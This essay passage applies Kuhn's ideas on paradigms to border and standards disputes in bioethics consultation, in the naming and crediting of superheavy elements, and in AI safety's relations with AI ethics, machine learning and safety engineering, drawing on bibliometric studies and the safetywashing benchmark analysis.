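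Other critics disagreed about what consultants should be doing. *The Failure of the Consult Model* used data from the first survey to question whether consultation was ethically legitimate, and proposed replacing it with mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties reach their own agreement. A certificate for giving good recommendations would be of little use to a mediator. The title of *Clinical Ethics Credentialing and the Perilous Cart-Before-the-Horse Problem* (2014) expresses a related worry, that bioethicists were certifying people too early. These are standards disputes, because the critics and supporters of certification disagree about what good consultation is.

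Certification was still voluntary in 2025 and probably remains so in 2026. No state appears to require it, and hospitals can appoint consultants who do not have it. Fox and her colleagues estimated that 27,000 people were doing the work, so even a thousand certified consultants would be less than 4 per cent of them. ASBH has made a claim to the public and to hospitals, but it lacks the legal monopoly that physicians have over prescribing and surgery. Hospitals are still working on how to measure the service. In 2022 a group of hospital ethics leaders began collecting figures on the number of consultations and the time they take, according to the Catholic Health Association's *Health Care Ethics USA Archives*, but neither figure measures the quality of the advice.

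### Whether the dispute says anything about medical science

Medical researchers kept their paradigms throughout. By the 1960s they had largely accepted the randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients to treatments at random, as the best test of a new drug. Physiologists and virologists had textbooks, well-defined problems and agreed ways of recognising a solution. Physicians did later argue among themselves about method, especially in the 1990s, when advocates of "evidence-based medicine" wanted trials to count for more and clinical experience for less, but bioethicists did not start that dispute.

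After Beecher's article, people came to regard some accepted methods of medical research as illegitimate because they wronged the people involved. This could be called a standards dispute, but Kuhn was writing about objections that a method gives unreliable results. The Willowbrook researchers found evidence of two distinct types of infectious hepatitis. A virologist could accept that finding and still believe that nobody should have infected the children. New rules on consent changed which experiments researchers could do, without changing what counted as evidence about hepatitis.

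The definition of death is a harder case. In 1968 a Harvard committee chaired by Beecher proposed treating patients with permanently non-functioning brains as dead, even if machines kept their hearts beating. Physicians could test for the condition and agree on the result, but whether a person in that condition has died is partly a philosophical question that physicians had previously answered largely on their own. Here the ownership dispute affected a concept that doctors use in their work, but it did not require them to revise their understanding of how the brain or heart functions.

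In medicine, then, researchers agreed on their methods while their profession spent decades disputing who should make certain decisions. A defender of the argument from borders could object that it was never meant to apply to medicine, because Kuhn made an exception for fields that serve an outside need. But that exception would also cover much of AI safety.

### Whether bioethics can be immature

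Bioethics looks immature by several of Kuhn's criteria. Its practitioners disagree about foundations, about whether to advise or mediate, and about how to tell whether a consultation went well. But it is arguably not a science, so "immature" may be the wrong description. Bioethicists mostly ask what people ought to do. They use facts about prognosis and pain, and Fox's surveys are ordinary social science, but no survey could establish whether Quinlan's doctors should have disconnected the ventilator. Calling bioethics preparadigmatic may be like saying the same of contract law, where lawyers also disagree about fundamentals and nobody expects one of them to give the field its first paradigm, as Newton's *Opticks* did for optics.

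However, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with the national commission that Congress set up in 1974 to write principles for research on human subjects, reported that its members often agreed about particular cases even though they gave different reasons. Kuhn's physicists relied on shared examples in much the same way. Bioethicists also teach their students such examples, including Willowbrook and Quinlan.

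A mature field needs more than admired examples, however. It also needs puzzles that its able members can count on solving. Routine questions in bioethics come close to this, such as whether a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion, but the disputes between families and doctors that often lead to a consultation do not. If Evans is right, the government also did much to decide which arguments prevailed in bioethics, whereas Kuhn thought that scientists accept only their colleagues as judges.

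The case therefore supports the conclusion that a field with a mature science behind it can have an ownership dispute that lasts for decades, and that the success of the science may even help cause the dispute. This is evidence against the claim that a paradigm settles who owns a subject. But the case doesn't show that bioethics is mature, so someone could still argue that every lasting border dispute has at least one immature party, and that here it was the bioethicists.

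## Chemists and physicists over the discovery of new elements

Specialists who have learned from different examples can mean different things by the same word. Kuhn illustrated this with a story he heard from James K. Senior, an investigator who had asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. Both answered without hesitation. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, which explains pressure and temperature by the motion of separate particles. The physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum, the pattern of light that atoms produce when they are joined together.

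The disagreement did no harm, since each man could keep his own answer and carry on with his research. Chemists and physicists have had more trouble with new elements, because there is only one periodic table and somebody has to decide what goes into it. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) and its counterpart for physics, IUPAP, have both claimed a part in that decision. Physics and chemistry are the standard examples of mature sciences, so the lack of a paradigm on one side can't explain this quarrel, as it might explain one involving machine learning or bioethics.

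### Making an element and proving it

Uranium is the element with 92 protons in its nucleus, which gives it the atomic number 92. By 2016 the periodic table had 26 heavier elements, ending with oganesson, number 118. In *The Search for Superheavy Elements*, Kragh (2017) describes how researchers made these elements and why they quarrelled.

The usual method is to fire a beam of light nuclei at a heavy target and hope that two nuclei fuse, combining their protons. In 1969 a team at Berkeley in California made element 104 from carbon, which has 6 protons, and californium, which has 98. Fusion is rare, and the products soon decay. The Berkeley group identified element 101 in 1955 from only 17 atoms, and one later experiment on element 108 produced a single atom.

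Researchers can often identify such an atom from its remains. Many heavy nuclei give off an alpha particle, which carries away two protons. A nucleus of element 106 that decays twice in this way becomes element 104 and then element 102. If researchers recognise the later nuclei by the energy and timing of their decays, they can count back to the original. Other nuclei split into two large fragments. This process, called spontaneous fission, is by itself much weaker evidence of how many protons the nucleus had. When the atoms last long enough, chemists can also study how they behave in solution or in compounds.

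Kuhn called the search for elements to fill gaps in the periodic table "a standard project for normal science". He was writing about the 1890s, but the description also fits the later work. In the late 1960s theorists revised their prediction of which nuclei might be unusually stable, from those with 126 protons to those with 114, and experimenters have still not reached the nuclei that theorists expect to last longest. But these were puzzles within an accepted theory of the nucleus, and atomic number remained the defining property of an element.

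Rival laboratories also agreed on how to reject a bad claim. In 1999 a Berkeley team announced elements 118 and 116, but neither other researchers nor the team itself could reproduce the result. The team withdrew the claim in 2002, after investigators concluded that some of the data were fabricated. In 1971 the Israeli physicist Amnon Marinov claimed evidence of element 112. Most specialists rejected this, partly because others could not reproduce his results and partly because his interpretation required nuclear states and fusion rates far outside accepted theory. The electricians of the 1740s had no comparable agreement about which claims to reject.

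### Berkeley, Dubna and Darmstadt

For about two decades, a group at Berkeley, California, under the nuclear chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleague Albert Ghiorso dominated the search for elements beyond uranium. In 1957 a Swedish, American and British team in Stockholm announced element 102 and named it nobelium. Neither the Berkeley group nor Soviet physicists could reproduce the result. Berkeley researchers claimed the element in 1958, but the Soviet physicists considered the Berkeley work only an indication of it. They produced their own evidence between 1958 and 1966. The Americans disbelieved some of it.

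The Americans and the Soviet laboratory at Dubna, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, later disputed the discovery of elements 103 to 106. For element 106, the Dubna team relied mainly on spontaneous fission, while researchers from Berkeley and nearby Livermore followed a chain of alpha decays. In the 1980s GSI, a German laboratory at Darmstadt, made elements 107, 108 and 109.

Chemists and physicists mostly disputed priority, meaning which laboratory or country had discovered an element first. Priority disputes differ from disputes over ownership or standards, because two researchers with the same training and the same standard of proof can both want the credit. The sociologist Robert Merton considered such conflicts a normal part of science, and chemists had fought over elements long before the Cold War. In the 1920s, supporters of the names "hafnium" and "celtium" disagreed so bitterly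 about element 72 that an international committee left it out of its 1925 table.

To decide who first made an element, people must first decide what counts as making one. In 1976 Seaborg and other Western specialists wrote that the lack of definite criteria had contributed significantly to the competing claims. The disputes over priority therefore led to a dispute over criteria, and the attempt to settle it led to a dispute over who should judge.

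### The working group and its criteria

By 1969 IUPAC's commission on names was complaining in its minutes that nuclear physicists were "exceedingly strongly attached to the right of the discoverer to select a name". The commission held that it could choose a name early, for convenience, without implying who had made the discovery. It proposed waiting five years before naming a new element, but American and Soviet researchers generally ignored the proposal. In 1974 the two unions appointed nine supposedly neutral experts to consider elements 104 and 105, but the experts never met as a group or issued a report.

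The unions tried again in 1985 with the Transfermium Working Group, named because fermium is element 100 and the disputed elements lay beyond it. Hofmann (2019), in *Criteria for New Element Discovery*, explains that the unions wanted criteria that would settle the existing claims, which by then extended to element 109. IUPAP nominated seven of the nine members and IUPAC two. The unions deliberately excluded people from the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany, which had claims to defend. Denys Wilkinson, a nuclear physicist at Oxford, chaired the group.

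In 1991 the group defined the discovery of an element as an experimental demonstration, "beyond reasonable doubt", that a nucleus exists with an atomic number not identified before and lasts at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. That is about how long a bare nucleus takes to acquire its outer electrons and become an atom with chemical properties. Some nuclear physicists would count anything that lives much longer than 10⁻²² seconds as a nucleus. A nucleus that lasted 10⁻¹⁸ seconds could therefore be real to a physicist but not an element to a chemist, much as helium was a molecule to one specialist and not to the other. Unlike in the helium case, the two fields needed a common answer, and the group chose one that suited chemists.

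The group also had to decide whether a second laboratory must repeat an experiment. Peter Armbruster of Darmstadt had proposed in 1985 that an element should receive a name only if the experiment was reproducible. The working group thought repetition was desirable but would not always require it, because detecting even one atom could take immense labour. It accepted that competent scientists might honestly disagree about when the evidence became convincing.

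The Transfermium Working Group applied its criteria in 1992. It credited Dubna with discovering element 102, for its 1966 work, and the Berkeley and Livermore team with discovering 106. Darmstadt received most of the credit for 107 to 109, though the group said only that the work gave confidence that 109 had been observed. Berkeley and Dubna shared credit for 103, 104 and 105. For 103, the group found that confidence had grown over a decade through several papers, none of them conclusive.

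Kuhn had come to a similar conclusion about oxygen. At least three people have a legitimate claim to have discovered it, and he thought it a mistake to expect a single discoverer and date. In his view, scientists can discover something in an instant only if they already have the concepts to recognise it. Researchers had the concept of element 103 before anyone made it, but they needed time to gather the evidence.

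Ghiorso and Seaborg rejected the verdict. They objected most strongly to sharing credit for element 104 and complained that a panel with seven members from the physics union had undervalued chemical contributions. Paul Karol, a nuclear chemist at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed and regretted that the panel had no expert in the chemistry of superheavy elements. Wilkinson's group replied that it saw no need to change any conclusion.

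The dispute was partly about how much weight chemical evidence deserved, but the critics had other motives too. Berkeley had just lost sole credit for elements it considered its own, so the charge of bias may have been boundary-work. Ghiorso and Seaborg also complained that the group had met with the Dubna scientists but not with Berkeley's, whereas Kragh reports that it visited all three laboratories.

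### Names for elements 104 to 109

IUPAC, rather than the working group, still had authority over names. In 1994 the American Chemical Society (ACS) endorsed one list of names, and a few months later IUPAC's commission recommended another.

| Element | ACS, 1994 | IUPAC, 1994 | IUPAC, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | rutherfordium | dubnium | rutherfordium |
| 105 | hahnium | joliotium | dubnium |
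| 106 | seaborgium | rutherfordium | seaborgium |
| 107 | nielsbohrium | bohrium | bohrium |
| 108 | hassium | hahnium | hassium |
| 109 | meitnerium | meitnerium | meitnerium |

Element 106 caused the most anger. The discoverers wanted to name it after Seaborg, who was 82, but the commission resolved that no element should be named after a living person. Seaborg protested that acknowledged discoverers had never before lost the privilege of naming an element. American chemists also questioned whether IUPAC had the authority to overrule them. IUPAC answered that discoverers may suggest a name but IUPAC makes the decision.

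IUPAC tried a compromise list in 1995, dropped its rule against naming elements after living people the following year, and approved the final names in 1997. The Americans got four of the six names they had asked for, and IUPAC named an element after Dubna. The quarrel was more about national prestige and whether an international body could overrule a laboratory than about the border between chemistry and physics, since the main opponents, the ACS and IUPAC, were both chemists' organisations.

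### The announcement of December 2015

The unions clashed openly over elements 113, 115, 117 and 118. A new joint working party under Karol recommended recognising all four. It credited element 113 to RIKEN, a Japanese laboratory, rather than to a team from Dubna and Livermore, mainly because RIKEN had better evidence for the atomic number. Laboratories in Dubna and the United States shared the credit for the others.

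On 30 December 2015 IUPAC announced the discoveries, before its executive committee had approved the working party's conclusions and apparently without consulting IUPAP. In *Discovery and Assignment of Elements with Atomic Numbers 113, 115, 117 and 118*, IUPAC's outgoing president said the chemistry union was "pleased and honored" to make the announcement, and thanked the members of the joint working party.

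Cecilia Jarlskog, a theoretical physicist at Lund University and president of IUPAP until 2014, attacked IUPAC at a symposium in 2016. She said everyone agreed that the discovery of superheavy elements belonged to physicists, and that IUPAC's managers lacked the competence to validate it. She wanted IUPAP to take the leading role. According to Scientific American, she also charged that IUPAC had unfairly dominated the assessments for years, and Karol acknowledged that he had dealt almost exclusively with IUPAC when preparing the reports. Criticism of the working party's verdicts on elements 115 and 117 worsened the dispute.

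This was an ownership dispute, because Jarlskog was arguing about which profession may judge. It depended little on who sat on the panels. Four of the five members of Karol's working party were physicists, and physicists had also been in the majority in 1992, when Berkeley's chemists complained of bias. But the chemistry union controlled the final decision and the announcement.

Chemists and physicists each had some basis for their claim. Chemists had traditionally been responsible for new elements, and in 1951 Seaborg and Edwin McMillan won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on elements beyond uranium, although McMillan remarked in his lecture that he was not a chemist. By 2016 researchers in the field were using detectors from high-energy physics and publishing mainly in physics journals. Kragh adds that most of them rarely thought of themselves as either chemists or physicists.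 Abbott had described a similar blurring of boundaries between professionals who work side by side.

### Revised criteria, still waiting for an element

In late 2016 the unions decided to set up another joint group to review the criteria. They chose its six members, and the group first met in May 2017. According to IUPAC's *On the discovery of new elements*, the group sent its report to the presidents of both unions on 25 May 2018, and the unions accepted comments until the end of March 2019. Sigurd Hofmann, who had led the Darmstadt work on element 112, chaired the group, and its other members included researchers from Dubna and Berkeley. The unions had kept people from claimant countries out of the 1985 group, but now they let specialists from the competing laboratories write the rules together.

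The final version appeared as Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues' *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Report)* (2020). Chemistry World's *Rules for element discovery get superheavy revamp* reported that the provisional version suggested how much weight to give different physical and chemical techniques. The group declined to provide a checklist on which a claim would succeed by meeting enough criteria. This approach addressed the kind of complaint Berkeley had made in the 1990s. On its website, IUPAP credits nuclear physicists with the search for heavier elements but calls the assessment of claims a task for both unions.

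Nobody appears to have used the new criteria yet, because no laboratory has presented a convincing case for element 119 or 120. In 2024 a team at Berkeley made element 116 by firing titanium at plutonium, which SciTechDaily's *Breaking Atomic Barriers* describes as a step towards attempting element 120. Dubna planned to look for element 119 in 2026 by firing titanium (22 protons) at berkelium (97). Its director, Grigory Trubnikov, hoped for first signs by September or October, according to ТАСС's *ОИЯИ готовится получить новый химический элемент осенью 2026 года* (2026). Рамблер's *Спустя пять лет подготовки Россия попробует изменить химию* reported his claim that competitors in Japan, America and Europe had seen nothing because their machines were not good enough.

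The four-month experiment did not show whether element 119 exists, and the laboratory plans another attempt from April to August 2027, according to Взгляд's *Российские ученые запланировали синтез 119-го элемента на 2027 год* (2026). Laboratories are therefore still competing after the revision of the criteria. We will not know whether the unions now agree on who decides until they have a claim to judge.

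### Whether a quarrel over names and credit counts

A defender of the argument from borders could object that these disputes are too shallow to matter, since Seaborg and IUPAC were arguing about what to call a few elements and not, like Wundt and Husserl, about the nature of logic. The objection is fair about the names. No experiment would have turned out differently if element 105 had remained hahnium, and people in any science can be vain about credit.

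Researchers disagreed about standards as well as names. They disputed whether someone must repeat an experiment before others accept it, and how much chemical methods should count. The conflict between the professions also continued on and off for decades. IUPAC's commission complained about physicists in 1969, Berkeley's chemists complained about a panel of physicists in the early 1990s, and Jarlskog complained about chemists in 2016.

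The unions wrote explicit rules because several laboratories wanted credit for the same element and somebody had to judge between them. Researchers already agreed on what an element was. So although Kuhn thought that scientists become concerned with explicit rules when they feel their paradigms are insecure, an argument about criteria is not enough to show that a field is immature or in crisis.

The disputants also did not challenge the underlying science. They kept using the same nuclear theory and periodic table while they appointed committees, complained about the members and appointed new ones. Kragh does raise a deeper question, whether oganesson can be said to exist when there may not be a single atom of it in the universe, and suggests that it might be better to call it a potential element. Laboratories tried to make element 119 without first settling this question.

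The case shows that two mature sciences can have a lasting dispute over ownership. It does not show that such disputes are common among mature sciences, and this one concerned a small part of each field, in which most chemists and physicists had no stake. The quarrel may also have stayed shallow because both sides trusted their paradigms. If so, whether the parties to a dispute have to argue about their foundations is better evidence of their maturity than whether they have a dispute at all.

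## AI safety research and the fields that claim its problems

AI safety researchers have not agreed on what AI safety is, whereas the chemists and physicists who quarrelled over new elements agreed on what an element was. AI ethics researchers, machine-learning researchers, safety engineers and computer security specialists all work on problems that AI safety researchers also claim. Some of them want a larger share of the money and attention, while others think that safety researchers' methods cannot support the conclusions drawn from them.

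### The definition researchers give and the one they use

Many safety researchers would accept a broad definition of their field, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) in *What Is AI Safety?* On this definition, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which set much of the field's early technical agenda, was similarly concerned with unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design.

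Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that explains how they sort cases. A study of biased hiring software aims to reduce harm from AI, so it counts as AI safety under the broad definition. In practice, many safety researchers treat such work as marginal or as someone else's, and reserve the term for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, defined machine-learning safety in 2021 as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the field's culture, reported that its practitioners generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events.

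The evidence for this gap consists of quotations from papers, websites and mission statements. It shows that both definitions are in use, but not how many researchers switch between them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the broad definition for two reasons. First, it explains why the field's central projects belong together. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material, and a definition limited to catastrophes would separate these problems despite their shared cause. The second reason is practical. They imagine three research communities, one open to all work on AI harms, one limited to future catastrophes and one limited to engineering methods. The open community prevents the most harm because its members choose projects only by how much harm each is likely to prevent.

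The second argument is mostly circular. A community that chooses its projects perfectly will do better than one that rules some out in advance, but adopting a broad name does not make anyone choose well, since funders could accept the definition and still back the wrong work.

This dispute is about both standards and ownership. People who disagree about the definition of AI safety disagree about which problems are legitimate. They also have practical interests at stake, since a field's borders affect who reads whose work, who sits on conference panels and whom politicians consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams, which a company could do without changing anyone's view of which harms matter most.

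### AI ethics and the measurement of a divide

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and filtered them using 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". Many irrelevant papers still got through, so they used a language model to remove those that were not mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

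Roytburg and Miller labelled each remaining paper by its keywords:

safety score = safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. For example, a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75, so it is mixed. Authors are scored the same way, using all their papers. The safety list includes general terms such as "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency", so a passing mention of one of these words may determine a label.

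Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of co-author links stayed within one camp. Roytburg and Miller call this a schism. But 51 per cent of the same authors had work that matched keywords from both lists.

The labels also create some of the separation. A joint paper counts towards the scores of everyone who wrote it, which makes their labels more alike, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have a joint paper in the data. The size of the divide therefore depends heavily on how mixed authors are counted.

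Roytburg and Miller compared their results with two kinds of random network, or null model. In one, they kept every co-author link and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed who was linked to whom. The real network was more divided than either, by more than chance would explain. However, both procedures break the connection between authors' labels and their co-authored papers, so they cannot show how much of the 83.1 per cent comes from that connection.

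The null models are more informative about bridging. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of them. (Their abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 per cent of papers, but the results are for authors.) They took this as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile. But shuffling the safety and ethics labels lowered the figure only to 86.4 per cent, and changing the links lowered it to 77.0 per cent. The concentration comes mostly from the shape of the co-author network, in which a few prolific people connect many others, and very little from the divide between safety and ethics.

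Their figures for distance are similarly mixed. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. But even fewer pairs of ethics authors, 15.0 per cent, were that close.

Roytburg and Miller did not measure any pair of mature fields in the same way, so the comparison most relevant to maturity is missing. Organic chemists presumably write few papers with nuclear physicists, and the share of links within each of those fields could well exceed 83 per cent. The study gives some evidence that safety and ethics researchers form partly separate groups, but it can't show that they are more separate than neighbouring sciences with paradigms, as the likelihood ratio requires.

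### Whether silence means peace

Researchers can also work apart without quarrelling. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how authors in AI ethics and AI safety deal with each other's field in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the AIES and FAccT conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset and the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

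A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. The engagement score measures how directly the authors discuss the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The integration score measures how far they combine the concerns of both fields in one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 and 4 as high, and sorted the papers into four groups by whether each score was high or low. They left out 19 papers because the full text was not online.

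| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from AI ethics. These 26 argue, for example, that people who worry about losing control of AI overestimate how well deployed systems work.

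The scores are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including every paper the model had first placed in one of the three small groups. Their initial agreement with the model was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.) Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures no longer measure independent agreement.

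They also checked only 100 of the papers classed as disengaged. Even if all 100 were classed correctly, as many as 3 per cent of the whole group could still be wrong. That is about 100 papers, a large number compared with the 163 in the other three groups. The finding that most authors do not discuss the divide would still hold, but the number of confrontational papers might change.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mention the other field, but the scores cannot show that this is deliberate, because an author may leave out the other field for many reasons. A chemist reporting a new catalyst does not discuss the border with physics, and nobody takes that as a refusal to engage. Kuhn's account would lead one to expect people doing normal science to say little about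 their field's borders. But members of an isolated school may say just as little because they don't read work from outside it. To tell settled work from isolation, someone would have to check whether researchers miss results from the other field that they need.

The sample also leaves out social media and web forums such as LessWrong, where people argue most freely and many safety researchers discuss their work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their papers may not reflect what happens there, so there is probably more open dispute than the 32 papers suggest. In the 163 papers that do engage with the other field or combine its concerns, authors mostly endorse or qualify particular risks and remedies. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded 1,254 judgements about these risks and remedies and classed only about 17 as outright rejections, although nobody compared its coding with an independent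 reader's.

### What the two fields count as evidence

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a narrower definition of safety, close to the one AI companies use when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards. A language model classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, identifying 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Safety's share of accepted papers grew from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when it overtook ethics, at 6.0 per cent.

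AI safety and AI ethics overlap in where they publish, despite talk of a "schism". General conferences on machine learning or language processing published 97.1 per cent of the safety papers and 65.8 per cent of the ethics papers. The papers differed more in the kinds of method and evidence they used.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
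| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these figures may reflect a lack of time and money more than a standards dispute of the kind Kuhn described, in which safety researchers would not accept studies of people as evidence. It reports a survey of 93 researchers from both fields and interviews with 17 of them. The researchers rated what kept them from doing research with human subjects on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of money 2.3, while doubts about whether the results would be useful or robust averaged 1.2. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than a thousand dollars. Another had planned a study with human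 subjects that would have cost $300,000, but could not run it after losing a grant.

Still, the two fields sometimes judge the same result differently. Several papers in Silva and Oduro's collection report that filters for toxic language, and some methods for training models to behave well, disadvantage speakers of African American English. A filter can score well on the benchmark its developers chose and still block harmless messages from people the benchmark hardly represents. These papers all present this disadvantage as an ethics problem, although a safety measure caused it. Silva and Oduro found that only three of the 254 papers focused on race describe racial harm in terms of safety. The definitions put most work on social bias under ethics, but Silva and Oduro coded vocabulary separately, so the definitions alone don't explain this result.

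Researchers in the two fields also disagree about whether an AI system can have a single correct set of values. Safety researchers often use reward modelling, training a system on people's judgements of which answers are better. Some confrontational papers question whether contested values can be combined into one target. If they cannot, a more accurate reward model would not solve the problem its developers set out to solve.

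Some of the complaints are about resources. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", according to which speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said of a conference meant to unite the fields that "the safety groups have money and presence". Roytburg and Miller also describe the complaint that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for engineers to act on. More funding for ethics research would answer part of the distraction argument, but it would not settle whether values can be combined into one target or whether a recommendation is useful if engineers cannot implement it. Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics therefore disagree about both who owns the problems and what standards the work should meet, though most published work in either field does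 not mention this dispute.

### Machine learning and the problem of separate progress

Machine-learning researchers once kept their distance from alignment. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics thought it "very fringe". Transformer is an online magazine whose main funder also pays for much AI safety research. Silva and Oduro's figures on where safety papers appear suggest that the main machine-learning conferences no longer exclude the work. The harder disagreement is over whether safety research achieves anything that ordinary progress in machine learning would not.

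Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why this is hard to answer, because it can count as either a safety result or a gain in capability. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The trained model is less likely to insult its users and much better at following instructions, which makes it a better product.

In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a test in *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* They collected many language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined them into one capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the single dimension along which the models differ most. They then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with capability scores across the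 models.

Scores on some benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, closely tracked general capability. Scores on others showed little relation to it or got worse as models improved. For example, more capable models knew more that would help someone build a weapon. When a benchmark correlated strongly with capability, developers could report progress on safety just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing and recommended that safety researchers focus on goals that can be measured separately from general capability.

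Suppose a laboratory reports that its new model scores 80 on a truthfulness test, up from 60. If other models of the same general ability also score about 80, the laboratory has probably found nothing that specifically improves truthfulness. If they score about 60, it may have found something that does.

A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A more capable model may make fewer false statements, and its users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation shows only that the improvement would probably have come without dedicated safety research. It was also measured only on the models in the sample, and it may change when developers adopt new training methods. The test therefore helps to decide which work deserves safety funding, but it cannot determine whether a system is safe.

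Researchers have since also questioned what the benchmarks measure. About three-quarters of the papers from each field in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's three small groups discuss whether evaluations support the claims people base on them. One group of researchers complained in 2025 that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they are supposed to measure. An industry researcher told Bo and colleagues that people are obsessed with a single number, which they choose arbitrarily and then treat as the measure of goodness. Statisticians would recognise this dispute. The Common Task Framework, which served machine learning so well, works when the score measures what people want, as it roughly does for speech recognition, but safety researchers often can't be sure that it does.

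A smaller quarrel concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the step-by-step processes inside a trained model. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, that newcomers trained in safety programmes do not engage seriously with academic conferences and therefore reinvent existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability, wrote in 2024 that the field's attractions included students, grants and free pizza. The language researchers' complaint seems similar to that of statisticians who said data scientists had taken over their work under a new name.

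Silva and Oduro counted 761 interpretability papers at the ten conferences, more than a third of all the safety papers. The subject is well established there, though the count doesn't show how many authors came through safety programmes. The dispute over interpretability is about ownership, because it is mainly about credit and recruits. The dispute over capability and safety is about what counts as progress, so giving safety researchers their own departments would not resolve it.

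### What safety engineers and security researchers say is missing

Safety engineers were preventing harm from aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices long before anyone spoke of AI safety. They identify the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each is, and recommend changes. By "system" they usually mean the machine together with the people and organisations around it.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft instructions for patients going home. The model is right 99 times in 100, and a nurse has to approve every draft. Someone testing the model would try to reduce the remaining errors. A safety engineer would also ask what nurses do after approving several hundred correct drafts in a row, and how the hospital would learn of a mistake. If busy nurses begin to approve drafts without reading them, patients may be at more risk than one would expect from the error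 rate. A more accurate model could make this worse, because nurses would have less reason to stay alert.

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe made this kind of criticism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which compared the vocabulary of the 2016 agenda with real failures of deployed AI systems. The vocabulary described a range of those failures, but they concluded that researchers needed a wider, sociotechnical framework that includes people and institutions to understand why safety measures fail or succeed in practice. Silva and Oduro's figures suggest that the criticism still applied to conference papers in 2025. Fewer than 1 in 100 safety papers drew on deployed systems, and about 1 in 250 involved an audit.

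Some researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Laura Weidinger and colleagues, for example, proposed in 2023 that a sociotechnical approach taken from safety engineering could coordinate the work of safety and ethics researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that many technical projects fit this description. Work on reward misspecification, where a system is trained towards a goal that differs from what its designers wanted, can be seen as identifying a hazard. But they object to counting only work that uses engineering methods as AI safety, because this would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, attempts to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and proposals to license the training of large models. They add that traditional safety engineers have never had to deal with anything like a machine that pursues its own goals.

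Safety engineers might reply that they have long dealt with pilots and plant operators, who also pursue their own goals. But operators cannot usually be copied a thousand times or retrained overnight, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument has some merit. How much of the engineers' experience applies to AI is partly an empirical question. Engineers could analyse the hazards of deployed AI systems and see whether their analyses predict failures that tests of the model alone had missed.

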